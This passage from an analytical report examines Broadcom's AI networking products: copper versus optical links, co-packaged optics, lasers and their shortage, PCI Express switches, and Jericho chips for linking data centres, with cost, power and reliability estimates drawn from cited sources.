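The 45 dB has to cover losses in the chip's package, the circuit board and the connector at each end, as well as in the cable. For a 200-gigabit lane, Kohli and Teissier put the loss between the processor and a port at the edge of the board at 22 dB. If both ends lost that much, only 1 dB would be left for the cable. A copper link therefore needs short paths across the boards or a way to bypass them.

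One way to avoid them is co-packaged copper, in which the cable attaches directly to the chip's package. The table compares the two designs with a budget of 45 dB. The losses are made-up round numbers, and each rises by 50% when the lane speed doubles.

| | Ordinary board, 200G | Ordinary board, 400G | Co-packaged copper, 200G | Co-packaged copper, 400G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss outside the cable | 25 dB | 37.5 dB | 10 dB | 15 dB |
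| Left for the cable | 20 dB | 7.5 dB | 35 dB | 30 dB |
| Cable loss per metre | 20 dB | 30 dB | 20 dB | 30 dB |
| Reach | 1 m | 0.25 m | 1.75 m | 1 m |

With ordinary boards, doubling the speed cuts the reach by three quarters, because the boards use up more of the loss budget and each metre of cable loses more signal. Co-packaged copper restores the lost reach in this example.

The estimated reach of real cables also falls quickly as lane speeds rise. Semtech's *Addressing the Copper Reach Challenge* gives passive copper a reach of 1.5 metres at 100 gigabits per lane and less than 1 metre at 200. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, put the reach at about 1 metre for 200-gigabit lanes and expect only tens of centimetres for 400-gigabit lanes.

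Co-packaged copper does seem to extend the reach of copper links. Marvell's *Powering AI with 224G LR SerDes and Co-Packaged Copper* demonstrates a 200-gigabit SerDes that sends data over a 2.5-metre cable. A demonstration is easier than running thousands of cables in a hot rack, but it suggests that one metre isn't a firm limit. Marvell is a competitor, so Broadcom isn't the only company that can offer this.

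### Power, cost and delay compared with optics

Copper is much cheaper than optics. *InfinitePOD* (Shou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists a 1.6 Tb/s copper cable at $199.60 and 0.1 watts, and an optical module of the same speed at $850 and 25 watts. An optical link needs a module at each end, so it costs $1,700 before the fibre, 8.5 times as much as the copper cable. At 400 Gb/s, two modules cost $720 and the copper cable costs $63.60. Ding and Kataria's module price would double that gap.

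A rack of 72 accelerators with 14.4 Tb/s each needs 648 links of 1.6 Tb/s for its scale-up network. At these prices, copper cables would cost about $130,000 and optical modules about $1.1 million. The modules would also draw 32 kilowatts. Nvidia made a similar estimate in 2024 for its previous rack, which had half the bandwidth per GPU. It said optical modules would use 20 kilowatts of the rack's 120-kilowatt budget, according to Bernadskiy and colleagues.

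Those figures leave out the SerDes circuits in the chips, which also use power when the cable is copper. The next table includes them, and its last column applies both estimates to an accelerator with 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth.

| Type of link | Kohli and Teissier, picojoules per bit | Bernadskiy and colleagues, picojoules per bit | Watts per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper | 5 | 5 | 72 |
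| Co-packaged optics | 8 | 12 | 115 to 173 |
| Plug-in optics without a DSP | 10 | 13 | 144 to 187 |
| Ordinary plug-in optics | 13.5 | 21 | 194 to 302 |

Bernadskiy and colleagues work at Lightmatter, which sells optical links, and some of Shou's co-authors work at Lightelligence, another optics company. They have no commercial reason to exaggerate copper's advantages, so their figures are good support for Tan's claims about power and cost.

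Signals travel through copper and glass at similar speeds, but copper links have less delay because they use fewer circuits to restore the signal. According to slides from Dell, an ordinary optical link has four DSPs or other signal-restoring circuits, two in the chips and two in the modules. A passive copper link has only the two in the chips. Optical links also fail more often, at up to 100 times the rate of copper links according to Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure*.

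But copper may not remain the lowest-power option until 2028. Lightmatter gives 4.3 picojoules per bit for its own design, which stacks the optical parts under the processor. Kohli and Teissier expect about 2 picojoules per bit from a design with small lasers called VCSELs, based on a prototype running at 108 gigabits per lane. The first figure comes from a supplier and the second is a projection, so they don't refute Tan, but he still has to compare copper with the optics customers will be able to buy in 2028 rather than with today's plug-in modules.

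The savings are also mostly limited to scale-up. *MixNet* (2025) calculates that using copper for the short links between servers and their first switch in a scale-out network lowers the total cost only slightly.

### Can customers stay on copper at 400 gigabits?

Tan's forecast depends heavily on co-packaged copper. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack contains more than 5,000 copper cables with a total length of 3.2 kilometres, according to Kohli and Teissier, so the average cable is about 64 centimetres long. If 400-gigabit lanes reach only tens of centimetres with ordinary boards, many of those cables would be too long. In June 2026, Tan told analysts that Broadcom's 200-gigabit and 400-gigabit SerDes were "driving co-packaged copper with Ethernet and PCI Express switches" (transcript on VectorShift). He didn't say how far a 400-gigabit signal could travel.

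Customers could keep the slower lanes and use more of them. Broadcom promotes the 100-gigabit version of Tomahawk 6 for its "extended copper reach", according to Blocks and Files' *Broadcom launches latest version of Tomahawk family at datacenters* (2025). But doubling the lanes doubles the wires, and the rack already holds thousands of cables. Microsoft says electrical interference also makes hundreds of slow channels impractical in dense copper cables.

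Nvidia's Rubin generation doubles the bandwidth of each copper lane by using SerDes that send data in both directions over the same lane, according to *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026).

Active copper cables, which have chips in their connectors to strengthen the signal, reach farther than passive ones. Semtech says its chips extend the reach to 5 metres at 100 gigabits per lane and 3 metres at 200, using an extra 1.1 picojoules per bit. The Next Platform reported that Broadcom designed the SerDes in Tomahawk 5 to drive active cables of up to four metres at 100 gigabits. Kohli and Teissier write that active cables typically use more power than optics, but their numbers don't support this for Semtech's chips. Adding 1.1 picojoules per bit to their 5 for a passive link gives about 6, compared with 8 for co-packaged optics.

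### When a scale-up group outgrows the rack

Three metres is enough to reach a neighbouring rack but not to span a whole row. Broadcom advertises Tomahawk 6 for groups of 512 accelerators, which would need eight racks at 72 per rack.

In a single-tier network, every accelerator has a link to every switch. If the switches are spread evenly over the eight racks, only an eighth of an accelerator's links stay inside its own rack. The rest run to other racks, and most of those would need optics. Customers could instead put a first tier of switches in each rack, connect the accelerators to it with copper and use optics only for links to a second tier. That saves optical modules at the accelerators' end, but the second tier adds switches and delay.

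Broadcom can therefore offer a customer an all-copper network or a single-tier group of 512, but probably not both at once. Tan's argument works best for groups that fit in one or two racks. These will remain important for a while, since Nvidia has announced groups of 144 GPU packages for 2027.

Microsoft points out that copper's short reach forces companies to pack many accelerators into one rack, which then uses hundreds of kilowatts and is hard to cool.

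Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 accelerators with plug-in optical modules, as Bernadskiy and colleagues describe. Huawei chose a larger group of accelerators over lower power consumption. A company with less powerful accelerators may gain more from a large group, so other companies may not make the same trade-off.

The opinion piece *CPO Will Dominate Scale-Up*, in Semiconductor Engineering, predicts that scale-up networks will move from copper to optics, mainly co-packaged optics, within five years. This shift could happen even if Tan is right about 400-gigabit lanes in 2028.

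Microsoft is working on another alternative, a cable that carries data as light from hundreds of tiny LEDs, each running at low speed. It reaches up to 50 metres and uses up to 68% less power than ordinary optical cables. It fits existing ports, so customers wouldn't need new switches. Microsoft expects to commercialize the cable by late 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft expects to commercialize MicroLED datacenter cables by late 2027*. That would put it on the market before Tan's 400-gigabit lanes.

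### PCI Express switches

Inside a server, PCI Express connects the main processors to accelerators, network cards and storage drives. Each device typically uses up to 16 lanes, so eight accelerators and eight network cards can need 256 lanes, more than a pair of server processors usually provides. A PCI Express switch solves this by letting several devices share one connection to a processor.

Unlike an Ethernet switch, a PCI Express switch forwards each read or write to the device that holds the memory address. It also gives devices a direct path to each other, which remote direct memory access can use when the accelerator and the network card are attached to the same switch.

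PCI Express 6.0 is the current generation in new AI servers. It runs at 64 gigabits per second per lane and uses four voltage levels, as 200-gigabit Ethernet does. Sixteen lanes carry up to 128 gigabytes per second each way, twice as much as with version 5.0. An 800-gigabit network card needs 100 gigabytes per second each way, so a 16-lane version 5.0 slot would be too slow to run it at full speed. In 2025, the group that sets the standard published version 7.0, which doubles the lane speed again.

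Tan said in September 2026 that Broadcom continued "to be the leader in every generation of PCI Express switching", according to StatementDog's transcript. CRN also reported the claim. He gave no market share or revenue to support it.

Broadcom's main rivals are Astera Labs and Microchip, which have both introduced PCI Express 6.0 switches. Astera's revenue forecast for its switch chips suggests it is a serious competitor. Nvidia is also a threat because it builds a PCI Express switch into its ConnectX-8 network card, so a server with that card may not need a separate switch chip.

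In June, Tan grouped PCI Express switches with Ethernet switches as part of scale-up inside the rack. In September, he put PCI Express switches in their own category, "scaling in". He counted them as AI networking both times.

### How Broadcom earns money from SerDes

An accelerator with 14.4 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth needs 72 SerDes lanes at 200 gigabits each, and the switches at the other end of its cables need 72 more. If Broadcom makes both the accelerator and the switches, it counts the first 72 lanes as custom accelerator revenue and the other 72 as networking revenue. In a torus of TPUs, all the SerDes count as accelerator revenue.

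SerDes also help Broadcom win the accelerator orders. When Tan explained in September why he expected Google to stay with Broadcom, he named SerDes first, before other technologies such as memory integration and advanced packaging.

Broadcom doesn't publish how much it earns from SerDes, or how that amount divides between accelerators and networking. For the third quarter, it said accelerators made up 73% of AI revenue, but it didn't split AI networking revenue into Ethernet switches, PCI Express switches and other products. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the value of any lead it may have in SerDes.

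The split would matter for profit as well as sales. Kirsten Spears, then chief financial officer, told analysts in June that AI networking "has very rich margins" and that custom accelerators had lower ones. The same SerDes design may therefore be more profitable in a switch than in a TPU, although the accelerator's margin also depends on the memory and other parts sold with it.

Broadcom may earn more if customers move from copper to optics. A passive copper cable contains no chips, so Broadcom earns money only from the SerDes at its two ends. Optical links still need SerDes, and customers may also buy lasers and DSPs from Broadcom.

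## Optical DSPs, lasers and co-packaged optics

Copper cables reach only a few metres, but scale-out links can be up to 2 kilometres long, and up to 10 kilometres across a campus, according to *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026). Most of these links therefore carry data as light, and a plug-in optical module at each end converts between electrical signals and light. Other companies, such as Eoptolink, build modules around Broadcom's parts.

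### One bit's trip through a 1.6 Tb/s link

A 1.6 Tb/s module has eight electrical lanes of 200 gigabits per second on the side that faces the switch. In Marvell's diagram of such a module, the fibre side has eight lasers for sending and eight photodiodes (light detectors) for receiving. The DSP sits in the middle. A bit travels from one switch to another like this:

1. The first switch's SerDes sends the bit and its neighbour across the circuit board to the module as a single four-level pulse.
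2. The DSP corrects the distortion from the board and produces a clean pulse with fresh timing. It can also add extra check data for the optical part of the trip.
3. A driver circuit amplifies the pulse and applies it to a laser or modulator, which turns the four voltages into four levels of brightness.
4. The light travels through the fibre, taking about half a microsecond per 100 metres.
5. In the second module, a photodiode turns the light into a tiny current, and an amplifier turns the current into a voltage.
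6. The second module's DSP cleans up the signal again and sends it to the second switch, where another SerDes recovers the two bits.

Broadcom can supply the switch chips, DSPs, lasers and photodiodes. Its newest DSP, Taurus, has built-in laser drivers, and Broadcom (2026) says it works with the company's own lasers and photodiodes. Taurus converts eight electrical lanes of 200 gigabits per second into four optical lanes of 400 gigabits per second, so a module needs only four lasers.

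### EMLs, VCSELs and continuous-wave lasers

The three types of laser that Tan names differ mainly in how the data gets onto the light.

In a VCSEL (vertical-cavity surface-emitting laser), the driver varies the laser's brightness by changing the current through the laser itself. VCSELs are cheap but suit only short links, usually 100 metres or less. Broadcom makes a DSP for them, Sian2M, which Converge Digest describes as the first with VCSEL drivers and 200-gigabit lanes.

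An EML (electro-absorption modulated laser) puts a laser and a modulator on one chip. The laser stays at constant brightness, and the modulator absorbs more or less of its light depending on the voltage. Because the laser doesn't have to switch, its light has little noise and a very narrow range of wavelengths. Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers* says this makes EMLs well suited to fast links longer than 2 kilometres.

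A continuous-wave (CW) laser only provides steady light, and a separate silicon chip adds the data. That chip can split one laser's light among several lanes, which reduces the number of lasers needed but requires each to be more powerful.

Silicon can guide, split and modulate light but can't generate it efficiently, as 许 explains in *“InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告：光互联成AI新瓶颈*. Both EMLs and these CW lasers therefore use indium phosphide, which the industry is struggling to process enough of.

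### How many optical parts a cluster needs

If all scale-out links are optical and the network is not oversubscribed, each accelerator needs one link for each tier of switches, and each link needs two modules. An accelerator with a 1.6 Tb/s network connection therefore needs the parts below.

| Parts per accelerator | Two tiers | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Modules, each with one DSP | 4 | 6 |
| EMLs with 200-gigabit lanes | 32 | 48 |
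| EMLs with 400-gigabit lanes | 16 | 24 |

A two-tier network for 131,072 accelerators would use about 524,000 DSPs and, with 200-gigabit lanes, 4.2 million EMLs. It would need only 6,144 Tomahawk 6 chips, or one for every 85 DSPs. At the $850 per module that Shou and colleagues list, the modules would cost about $446 million, though DSP and laser makers would receive only part of that. Using copper between the servers and their first switch would halve the number of modules.

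Optical sales therefore grow with the number of accelerators, as switch sales do, but faster lanes can reduce the number of lasers. LightCounting founder Vladimir Kozlov expects companies to ship more than 100 million 1.6 and 3.2 Tb/s modules over five years, close to half of them using 400-gigabit lanes. Broadcom published his forecast with the Taurus announcement.

### Was Broadcom the only supplier of 1.6 Tb/s DSPs?

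Tan wrongly claimed in March 2026 that Broadcom was the only supplier of 1.6 Tb/s DSPs. Marvell had introduced one called Nova in 2023 and a more efficient successor, Ara, in 2024. On 12 March, eight days after Tan's call with analysts, Marvell (2026) said Ara was "shipping in mass volume to global customers". It also announced four more DSPs, with samples available that quarter.

There is better support for Broadcom's narrower claim that Taurus is the industry's first 1.6 Tb/s DSP with 400-gigabit optical lanes, as Ara's lanes run at 200 gigabits. But Broadcom only began sending Taurus samples to early customers in March, so the chip couldn't have made Broadcom the only supplier of DSPs for modules already in production.

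In *Broadcom's DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell*, Burke (2026) also describes a market with two strong competitors. Both companies quoted Kozlov in announcements made one day apart. He welcomed Broadcom's faster lanes and called Marvell's DSPs essential to many high-speed links.

Tan's later statements were easier to defend. In June he called Broadcom the "de facto standard" in 1.6 Tb/s DSPs (VectorShift's transcript), and in September he said it was "now the leader in leading-edge optical DSPs" (StatementDog's transcript). He gave no market share either time, so it's hard to tell whether Broadcom has overtaken Marvell or leads only in the newest designs.

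Marvell is also moving into lasers, Broadcom's other optical business. On 2 November, Marvell (2026) announced that it would combine with Lumentum, one of the largest laser makers. The combined company would offer switch chips, DSPs and lasers, much as Broadcom does.

### Broadcom's laser expansion

Kawwas told analysts in September 2026 that Broadcom was "more than tripling" its laser factories year on year. These plants, in the United States and Singapore, make EMLs, CW lasers and VCSELs. He said Broadcom had already expanded for 2026 and would increase capacity significantly over the next two years. Tan added that demand for lasers was "fast surpassing supply".

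Kawwas did not give a number of lasers, and one cannot be inferred from Broadcom's spending. The company expected capital expenditure of $1.4 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $532 million in the third, but that figure also covers a Singapore factory for substrates, the bases on which chips are mounted.

The market research firm TrendForce expected the industry's capacity for EMLs and the main type of CW laser to double in 2026, to about 50.7 million a month, Semiconductor Today reported in June. TrendForce expected Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric to account for a combined 55% of the market. Broadcom was among the top three in EMLs and, with Sumitomo, led in CW laser capacity. If Broadcom tripled its output while the industry doubled its own, Broadcom's share would rise by half, though Kawwas and TrendForce may be referring to different periods.

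Broadcom is one of the largest laser makers, so Tan's description of it as a leader is fair. In June he also applied the term "de facto standard" to lasers, but that is too strong for a market with several other large suppliers.

### How serious is the laser shortage?

The most detailed evidence of the shortage comes from Lumentum. In July 2026, its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said the company was shipping over 30% less than customers wanted, even with five indium phosphide factories, and that the gap had grown since the previous quarter. He predicted a worse shortage than the one in memory chips. By October, Lumentum had sold all its optical capacity until early 2029, according to 东方财富网's *缺货看不到尽头！美国光通信龙头：2029年初的产能也已售罄* (2026). On 26 November, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described supply as tightly constrained.

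A supplier benefits when customers worry about shortages and order early, but Nvidia has acted on its concern by investing $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, another laser maker. James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, writes that those two companies hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity. TrendForce doesn't rank Coherent among the top three laser suppliers, but the two sources may be counting different things, since indium phosphide factories also make other parts.

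TrendForce's total looks high for an industry with a shortage. At eight lasers per module, 50.7 million lasers a month is enough for 76 million modules a year, while Kozlov's forecast for the fastest modules averages a little over 20 million. Much of the capacity probably goes to slower modules, and some of the lasers will fail testing. The shortage seems to be worst for the more demanding types. According to 许, SemiAnalysis considers CW lasers for optics close to the switch chip especially scarce.

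Small wafers make it hard to catch up. Most indium phosphide wafers are 2 to 4 inches wide, while advanced silicon factories use 12-inch wafers, which have 9 to 36 times the area. Coherent is moving to 6-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 4-inch wafers.

A laser shortage lets Broadcom sell all the lasers it can make, including to module makers whose products go into clusters without Broadcom switches. It could also limit Broadcom's DSP sales, since a module maker that can't get lasers has no use for more DSPs.

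### What co-packaged optics removes

In a switch with plug-in modules, the electrical signal has to cross the circuit board before a module converts it to light. Co-packaged optics (CPO) moves the conversion into the switch chip's package. The electrical path is then so short that the signal arrives with little distortion, and the switch's own SerDes can drive the optical parts without a separate DSP. That end of the link no longer needs a plug-in module.

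The lasers remain. They often sit in a separate module that technicians can replace, and fibres carry their light to the package.

Citing tests at Meta, Broadcom (2025) says co-packaged optics use 65% less power than plug-in modules. For the 25-watt modules that Shou and colleagues list, that reduction would save about 16 watts per port, or about 1 kilowatt for a switch with 64 ports of 1.6 Tb/s.

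CPO saves a smaller share of power across the whole link than in the optics alone because the SerDes circuits still use power. Kohli and Teissier's estimates imply a saving of 41% for the link, and those of Bernadskiy and colleagues imply 43%. The saving for the whole cluster is about 3% if the network between racks uses 6% to 8% of the power, optics use 70% of that, and CPO cuts the optics' power by 65%. Even that assumes CPO at both ends of every link, while most network cards would probably keep plug-in modules.

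Three percent of a one-gigawatt data centre's power is 30 megawatts, enough to run a useful number of extra accelerators. But an operator could lose that benefit if CPO made the network less reliable.

### When a part fails

A technician can replace a broken plug-in module in minutes. The optical engine in a CPO switch, which converts the signals, is usually a permanent part of the package, so Kohli and Teissier argue that it should fail much less often than the electronics around it.

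Broadcom's Bailly switch, which uses co-packaged optics (CPO), has eight optical engines of 6.4 Tb/s each. If a whole engine fails, the switch loses an eighth of its capacity, or 16 ports of 400 gigabits. If only one port fails, replacing the switch takes all 128 ports offline, while replacing a pluggable module with two 400-gigabit connections takes only two offline. Even if CPO links failed a fifth as often as pluggable ones, always replacing the switch would cause about 13 times as many port-hours of downtime, assuming the repairs took equally long. An operator would more likely leave the dead port off and replace the switch after several failures.

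CPO also changes who pays for manufacturing faults. The module maker bears the cost of a faulty plug-in module, but a faulty optical engine can spoil a package that contains an expensive switch chip. If each of eight engines had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, about 8% of packages would have at least one bad engine. *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics* (2026) lists this change in responsibility among the effects of moving optics into the package, along with changes to repairs, upgrades and standards. According to the paper, some designs are likely to place the optics near the package instead of inside it, which keeps the electrical path short and makes repairs easier.

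Spare lanes could also reduce failures. For a design with many slow lanes, Kohli and Teissier expect 15% spares to bring the rate below 10 failures per billion hours of operation. These links could move to a spare lane without anyone opening the switch.

### Broadcom's CPO switches and the Meta test

Broadcom has built CPO versions of three generations of Tomahawk.

| CPO switch | Based on | Capacity | Progress |
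|---|---|---|---|
| Humboldt | Tomahawk 4 | 25.6 Tb/s | First generation |
| Bailly | Tomahawk 5 | 51.2 Tb/s | In a switch that Micas Networks put into volume production in 2025 |
| Davisson | Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 Tb/s | Broadcom began shipping it in October 2025 |

Meta ran the best-known test, using Bailly. In October 2025, Broadcom announced that the equipment had run for one million device-hours, counted in 400-gigabit ports, without a link flap, which is a brief loss of connection. In a plug-in module, dust in the light path can cause a flap, and even one can delay an entire all-reduce.

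Converge Digest describes the work as laboratory testing at high temperature. Heat adds stress to the parts, which makes the result more impressive, but a laboratory doesn't reproduce everything that can go wrong in a working data centre, such as technicians disturbing the fibres or letting dust into the connectors.

A million port-hours also accumulates quickly. Bailly has 128 ports of 400 Gb/s, so 15 switches would reach that total in about three weeks. In the two-tier network for 131,072 accelerators at 1.6 Tb/s each, the switches have the capacity of 1.57 million such ports and would reach it in 38 minutes. If a test records no flaps in a million port-hours, the true rate could still be as high as three per million (the usual 95% upper limit), or almost five flaps an hour in that cluster.

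Micas later reported four million hours without a link flap in trials of its own Bailly switch with large customers and equipment makers, according to Converge Digest. If the ports in those trials were typical, that lowers the upper limit to slightly more than one flap an hour.

Links can still fail permanently in a test with zero flaps. Meta found that the average time between link failures was about five times as long with CPO as with plug-in modules. In Broadcom's slides on the comparison, shown by ServeTheHome, modules with two 400-gigabit connections had much higher failure rates under laboratory stress. Permanent failures are rare, so a few more or fewer in a test of this length could change the ratio considerably. Still, these results make it unlikely that CPO links fail more often than plug-in ones, which was a reasonable worry before the test.

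Meta was collecting data from large-scale use before deciding on a broad deployment. Its engineer Drew Alduino said "the unanswered questions are still reliability, availability, and serviceability", Converge Digest reported.

### When CPO will bring in revenue

Tan told analysts in March 2026 that CPO would come "not this year, maybe not next year". Broadcom was already shipping Davisson, so he can't have meant that nobody was using CPO. The remark fits his case for copper inside racks, so he may have been thinking mostly of scale-up. In June he named CPO among the technologies in which Broadcom was the de facto standard. The two statements are compatible if Broadcom leads a market that is still small.

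In June, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Tan when revenue from optics and CPO would become meaningful. Tan answered the part of the question about networking's share of AI revenue but gave no date for CPO. In September he discussed DSPs and lasers but didn't mention CPO. He would have had good reason to mention it if he expected much CPO revenue in fiscal 2027.

According to Sun's timeline, Nvidia announced CPO switches in March 2025 for both Ethernet and InfiniBand, a competing network technology. It planned to release the InfiniBand switches later that year and the Ethernet ones in 2026. Those dates put Broadcom first with Ethernet CPO switches, but they don't show which company shipped more by late 2026. Nvidia's agreement with Coherent covers high-power CW lasers and the external modules that hold them, so Nvidia is clearly preparing for large volumes.

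Nvidia says its CPO switches use a quarter as many lasers per port as equivalent plug-in optics, are 3.5 times as power-efficient and make the network ten times as resilient. The efficiency figure implies a 71% power saving, close to Broadcom's 65%. Nvidia's largest Ethernet model has 512 ports at 800 gigabits per second, so the whole switch, rather than a single Nvidia chip, matches the capacity of four Tomahawk 6 chips.

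If CPO replaces plug-in modules, Broadcom will lose DSP sales on those links but could sell the optical engines together with the switch chip. Filling a 64-port switch with $850 modules costs $54,400, and much of that now goes to module makers. Customers may resist the change because they can make several suppliers of plug-in modules compete on price, while a CPO switch ties the optics to the maker of the switch. SemiAnalysis expects this loss of bargaining power to be one of the main considerations for scale-out networks, along with total cost and reliability.

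## Jericho chips, which connect separate data centres

Jericho is Broadcom's family of switch chips for links between buildings and sites. These chips carry less data than a Tomahawk of the same generation but have far more memory for waiting packets, which matters because data takes much longer to travel over these links.

### Why one cluster occupies several sites

Operators connect separate data centres mainly because of limits on electricity. DIGITIMES reported that Broadcom sees a need to combine data centres of 50 to 60 megawatts into single clusters. Nvidia's previous 72-GPU rack had a power budget of 120 kilowatts, so 60 megawatts could run at most 500 racks, or 36,000 GPUs, with nothing left for cooling. A million GPUs would need 28 such data centres. Some sites have several hundred megawatts, but splitting a million GPUs evenly across four sites would still require more than 400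 megawatts at each.

Spreading machines across several buildings also limits how many of them a single failure can stop, as The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4* points out.

Companies already train AI models across separate data centres. *SDR-RDMA* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had to use several clusters for GPT-4.5. xAI is extending its Colossus 2 cluster across several nearby sites, according to *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026).

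Engineers commonly use data parallelism between sites, so mainly gradients cross the long links. In a hierarchical all-reduce, the accelerators at each site first add their gradients together. The sites then exchange these totals, and each site distributes the result to its accelerators. Only one set of gradients per site crosses the long links, however many accelerators the site has.

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that set is 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A hundred links of 800 gigabits per second could send it in 81 milliseconds. Training two copies of a model at two sites therefore doesn't necessarily require a huge network, though customers may want one to divide the work in other ways.

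### How much memory a 100-kilometre link needs

Light takes half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through fibre, so an 800-gigabit-per-second link of that length holds 50 megabytes of data in transit.

If the switch at the far end runs short of memory, it sends a pause signal. The signal takes half a millisecond to reach the sender, which meanwhile puts another 50 megabytes onto the fibre. The receiving switch must therefore have room for 100 megabytes after it sends the signal, or it will lose packets. This reserve, called headroom, comes to about 1 megabyte per kilometre at 800 gigabits per second.

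| Length of link | Delay each way | Headroom for one 800-gigabit port | Headroom for 128 ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.5 microseconds | 0.1 MB | 13 MB |
| 2 km | 10 microseconds | 2 MB | 256 MB |
| 10 km | 50 microseconds | 10 MB | 1.3 GB |
| 100 km | 0.5 milliseconds | 100 MB | 12.8 GB |
| 1,000 km | 5 milliseconds | 1 GB | 128 GB |

A Tomahawk 6 has about 267 megabytes of packet memory for all its ports (Sharma, 2026, *Industry First 1.6T Liquid Cooled Switch*). Even if it reserved all of that as headroom, it could cover 128 ports only up to about 2 kilometres. For 100 kilometres it would need 48 times as much memory. The table also assumes only one class of traffic that must not lose packets, and each further class can need its own headroom.

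Microsoft ran into this problem with storage traffic in Azure, where links of tens of kilometres join the data centres in a region. Bai, Abdeen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Empowering Azure Storage with RDMA* that the switches on these links needed several gigabytes of headroom. Microsoft used switches with memory outside the chip and let all the ports share one reserve. This reserve could be smaller than the worst case would require because the ports are unlikely to become congested at the same time. In production, this design effectively eliminated packet loss from congestion. Storage traffic differs from training traffic, but the result shows that pausing can work over these distances if the switch has enough memory.

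### Inside Jericho 4

On 4 August 2025, Broadcom (2025) announced Jericho 4, a chip for links of 100 kilometres or more. It uses a 3-nanometre process and stores waiting packets in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the switch silicon.

Broadcom gives Jericho4's capacity as 51.2 Tb/s, but in the version for large routers only about half of that is available for connections outside the router. Mouser's *Broadcom BCM99450 Jericho4 Ethernet Switch Routers* lists 128 external lanes of 200 Gb/s each, or 25.6 Tb/s in total, and another 144 lanes that connect to Ramon chips. Ramon chips form the router's internal network, or fabric, which carries data between Jericho chips.

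Broadcom hasn't said how much HBM Jericho 4 has. At 25.6 Tb/s, the chip would need 3.2 gigabytes of headroom if every outward port had a 100-kilometre link. Jericho 2, which went into production in 2019, already had 8 gigabytes, so capacity is unlikely to be a problem. The memory's speed is a tighter limit, because each packet that waits there has to be written and then read back. The Next Platform reports that Jericho 4's memory has twice the bandwidth of Jericho 3-AI's.

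A router built from these chips schedules its traffic, instead of leaving network cards to find good paths as Tomahawk 6 and Thor Ultra do. Meta's *Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric* (2025) describes how this works with the previous generation. Suppose a packet enters at chip A and has to leave through port 7 of chip B:

1. Chip A puts the packet in a queue reserved for port 7 of chip B. This is called a virtual output queue. If port 7 is busy, packets for other ports don't have to wait behind this one.
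2. Chip A asks chip B for permission to send.
3. Chip B grants credits as port 7 becomes able to send more data.
4. Chip A cuts the packet into small cells and spreads them over all the available fabric links.
5. The Ramon chips forward the cells, and chip B puts the packet back together and sends it out in order.

When many senders transmit to the same port, their data waits at the fabric's entry points rather than inside it. To the network cards, the fabric works like an ordinary Ethernet switch that keeps packets in order, so the cards don't need to support packet spraying.

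### HyperPorts and encryption

The problem of large flows colliding can return between routers. If a hash assigns each of four 800-gigabit-per-second flows to one of four links independently, the flows use only 68% of the capacity on average.

Jericho 4 can combine four 800-gigabit links into one 3.2 Tb/s port, which Broadcom calls a HyperPort. All four flows in this example then fit regardless of the hash, an average gain of 46%, compared with Broadcom's claim of up to 70%. The gain is smaller on a route with many HyperPorts, because the hash still has to assign each flow to one of them. If such a route carried as many full-speed flows as it had 800-gigabit links, utilisation would rise from about 63% to 80%.

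Broadcom says a single Jericho 4 system can have 36,000 HyperPorts. The Next Platform says that would take 4,500 chips, or eight HyperPorts per chip, which is consistent with each chip's 25.6 Tb/s of outward capacity.

Data that leaves a company's buildings is easier to intercept, so every port can also encrypt its traffic at full speed using MACsec, a standard for protecting individual Ethernet links. When Microsoft combined MACsec with pause signals, Bai and colleagues found that some makers' switches treated other makers' pause signals as corrupted packets, because the standard didn't specify whether switches should encrypt those signals. Microsoft has since worked with suppliers on a common approach. Problems like this are why customers carefully test equipment from different makers before using it on the same link.

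### Meta's Jericho 3 networks

Meta tried several ways to fix congestion in ordinary Ethernet networks before it adopted a scheduled fabric. Assigning each destination a fixed uplink worked until a link failed. Choosing uplinks based on load caused packets to arrive out of order, and calculating each job's routes in advance became too complicated as the network grew.

Meta's scheduled fabric uses Jericho 3-AI chips in the leaf switches, which connect directly to the accelerators, and Ramon 3 chips in the switches that link the leaf switches together. One fabric connects 18,432 accelerators, enough for an entire data centre building, at 800 gigabits per second each with no oversubscription. The Arista leaf switch that Meta (2024) described for this design has 18 ports for accelerators, 20 for the fabric and 16 gigabytes of packet memory. Each Jericho chip serves 18 accelerators, so each building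 needs 1,024 Jericho chips, plus the Ramon chips.

Meta then joined five of these fabrics, enough for 92,160 accelerators. The connection between them is oversubscribed by 4.5 to 1, so if every accelerator sent data to another building at once, each would get about 178 gigabits per second. Meta considers this sufficient because it expects little traffic between buildings. It says the scheduled fabric balances traffic almost perfectly, but doesn't report how much faster training became.

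The links between regions have even more capacity. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network for its one-gigawatt Prometheus cluster, with 16 to 48 petabits (16,000 to 48,000 terabits) per second between each pair of regions. That equals 20,000 to 60,000 links of 800 gigabits per second, or 200 to 600 times the capacity in the gradient example, so Meta is clearly building for much more than one exchange between two copies of a model.

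The routers for these links use Jericho 3 chips. If each chip has 18 outward ports, as in the Arista switch, the links between one pair of regions need about 1,100 to 3,300 chips at each end. Jericho 4 would cut that to between 625 and 1,875. The routers need additional ports for the links into each region.

Meta chose deep-buffer switches for these routers so that it could use pause signals over long cables. Inside the buildings, its largest clusters use an unscheduled network of switches with little packet memory. Meta's choice is therefore better evidence for using Jericho between sites than for using it throughout a cluster.

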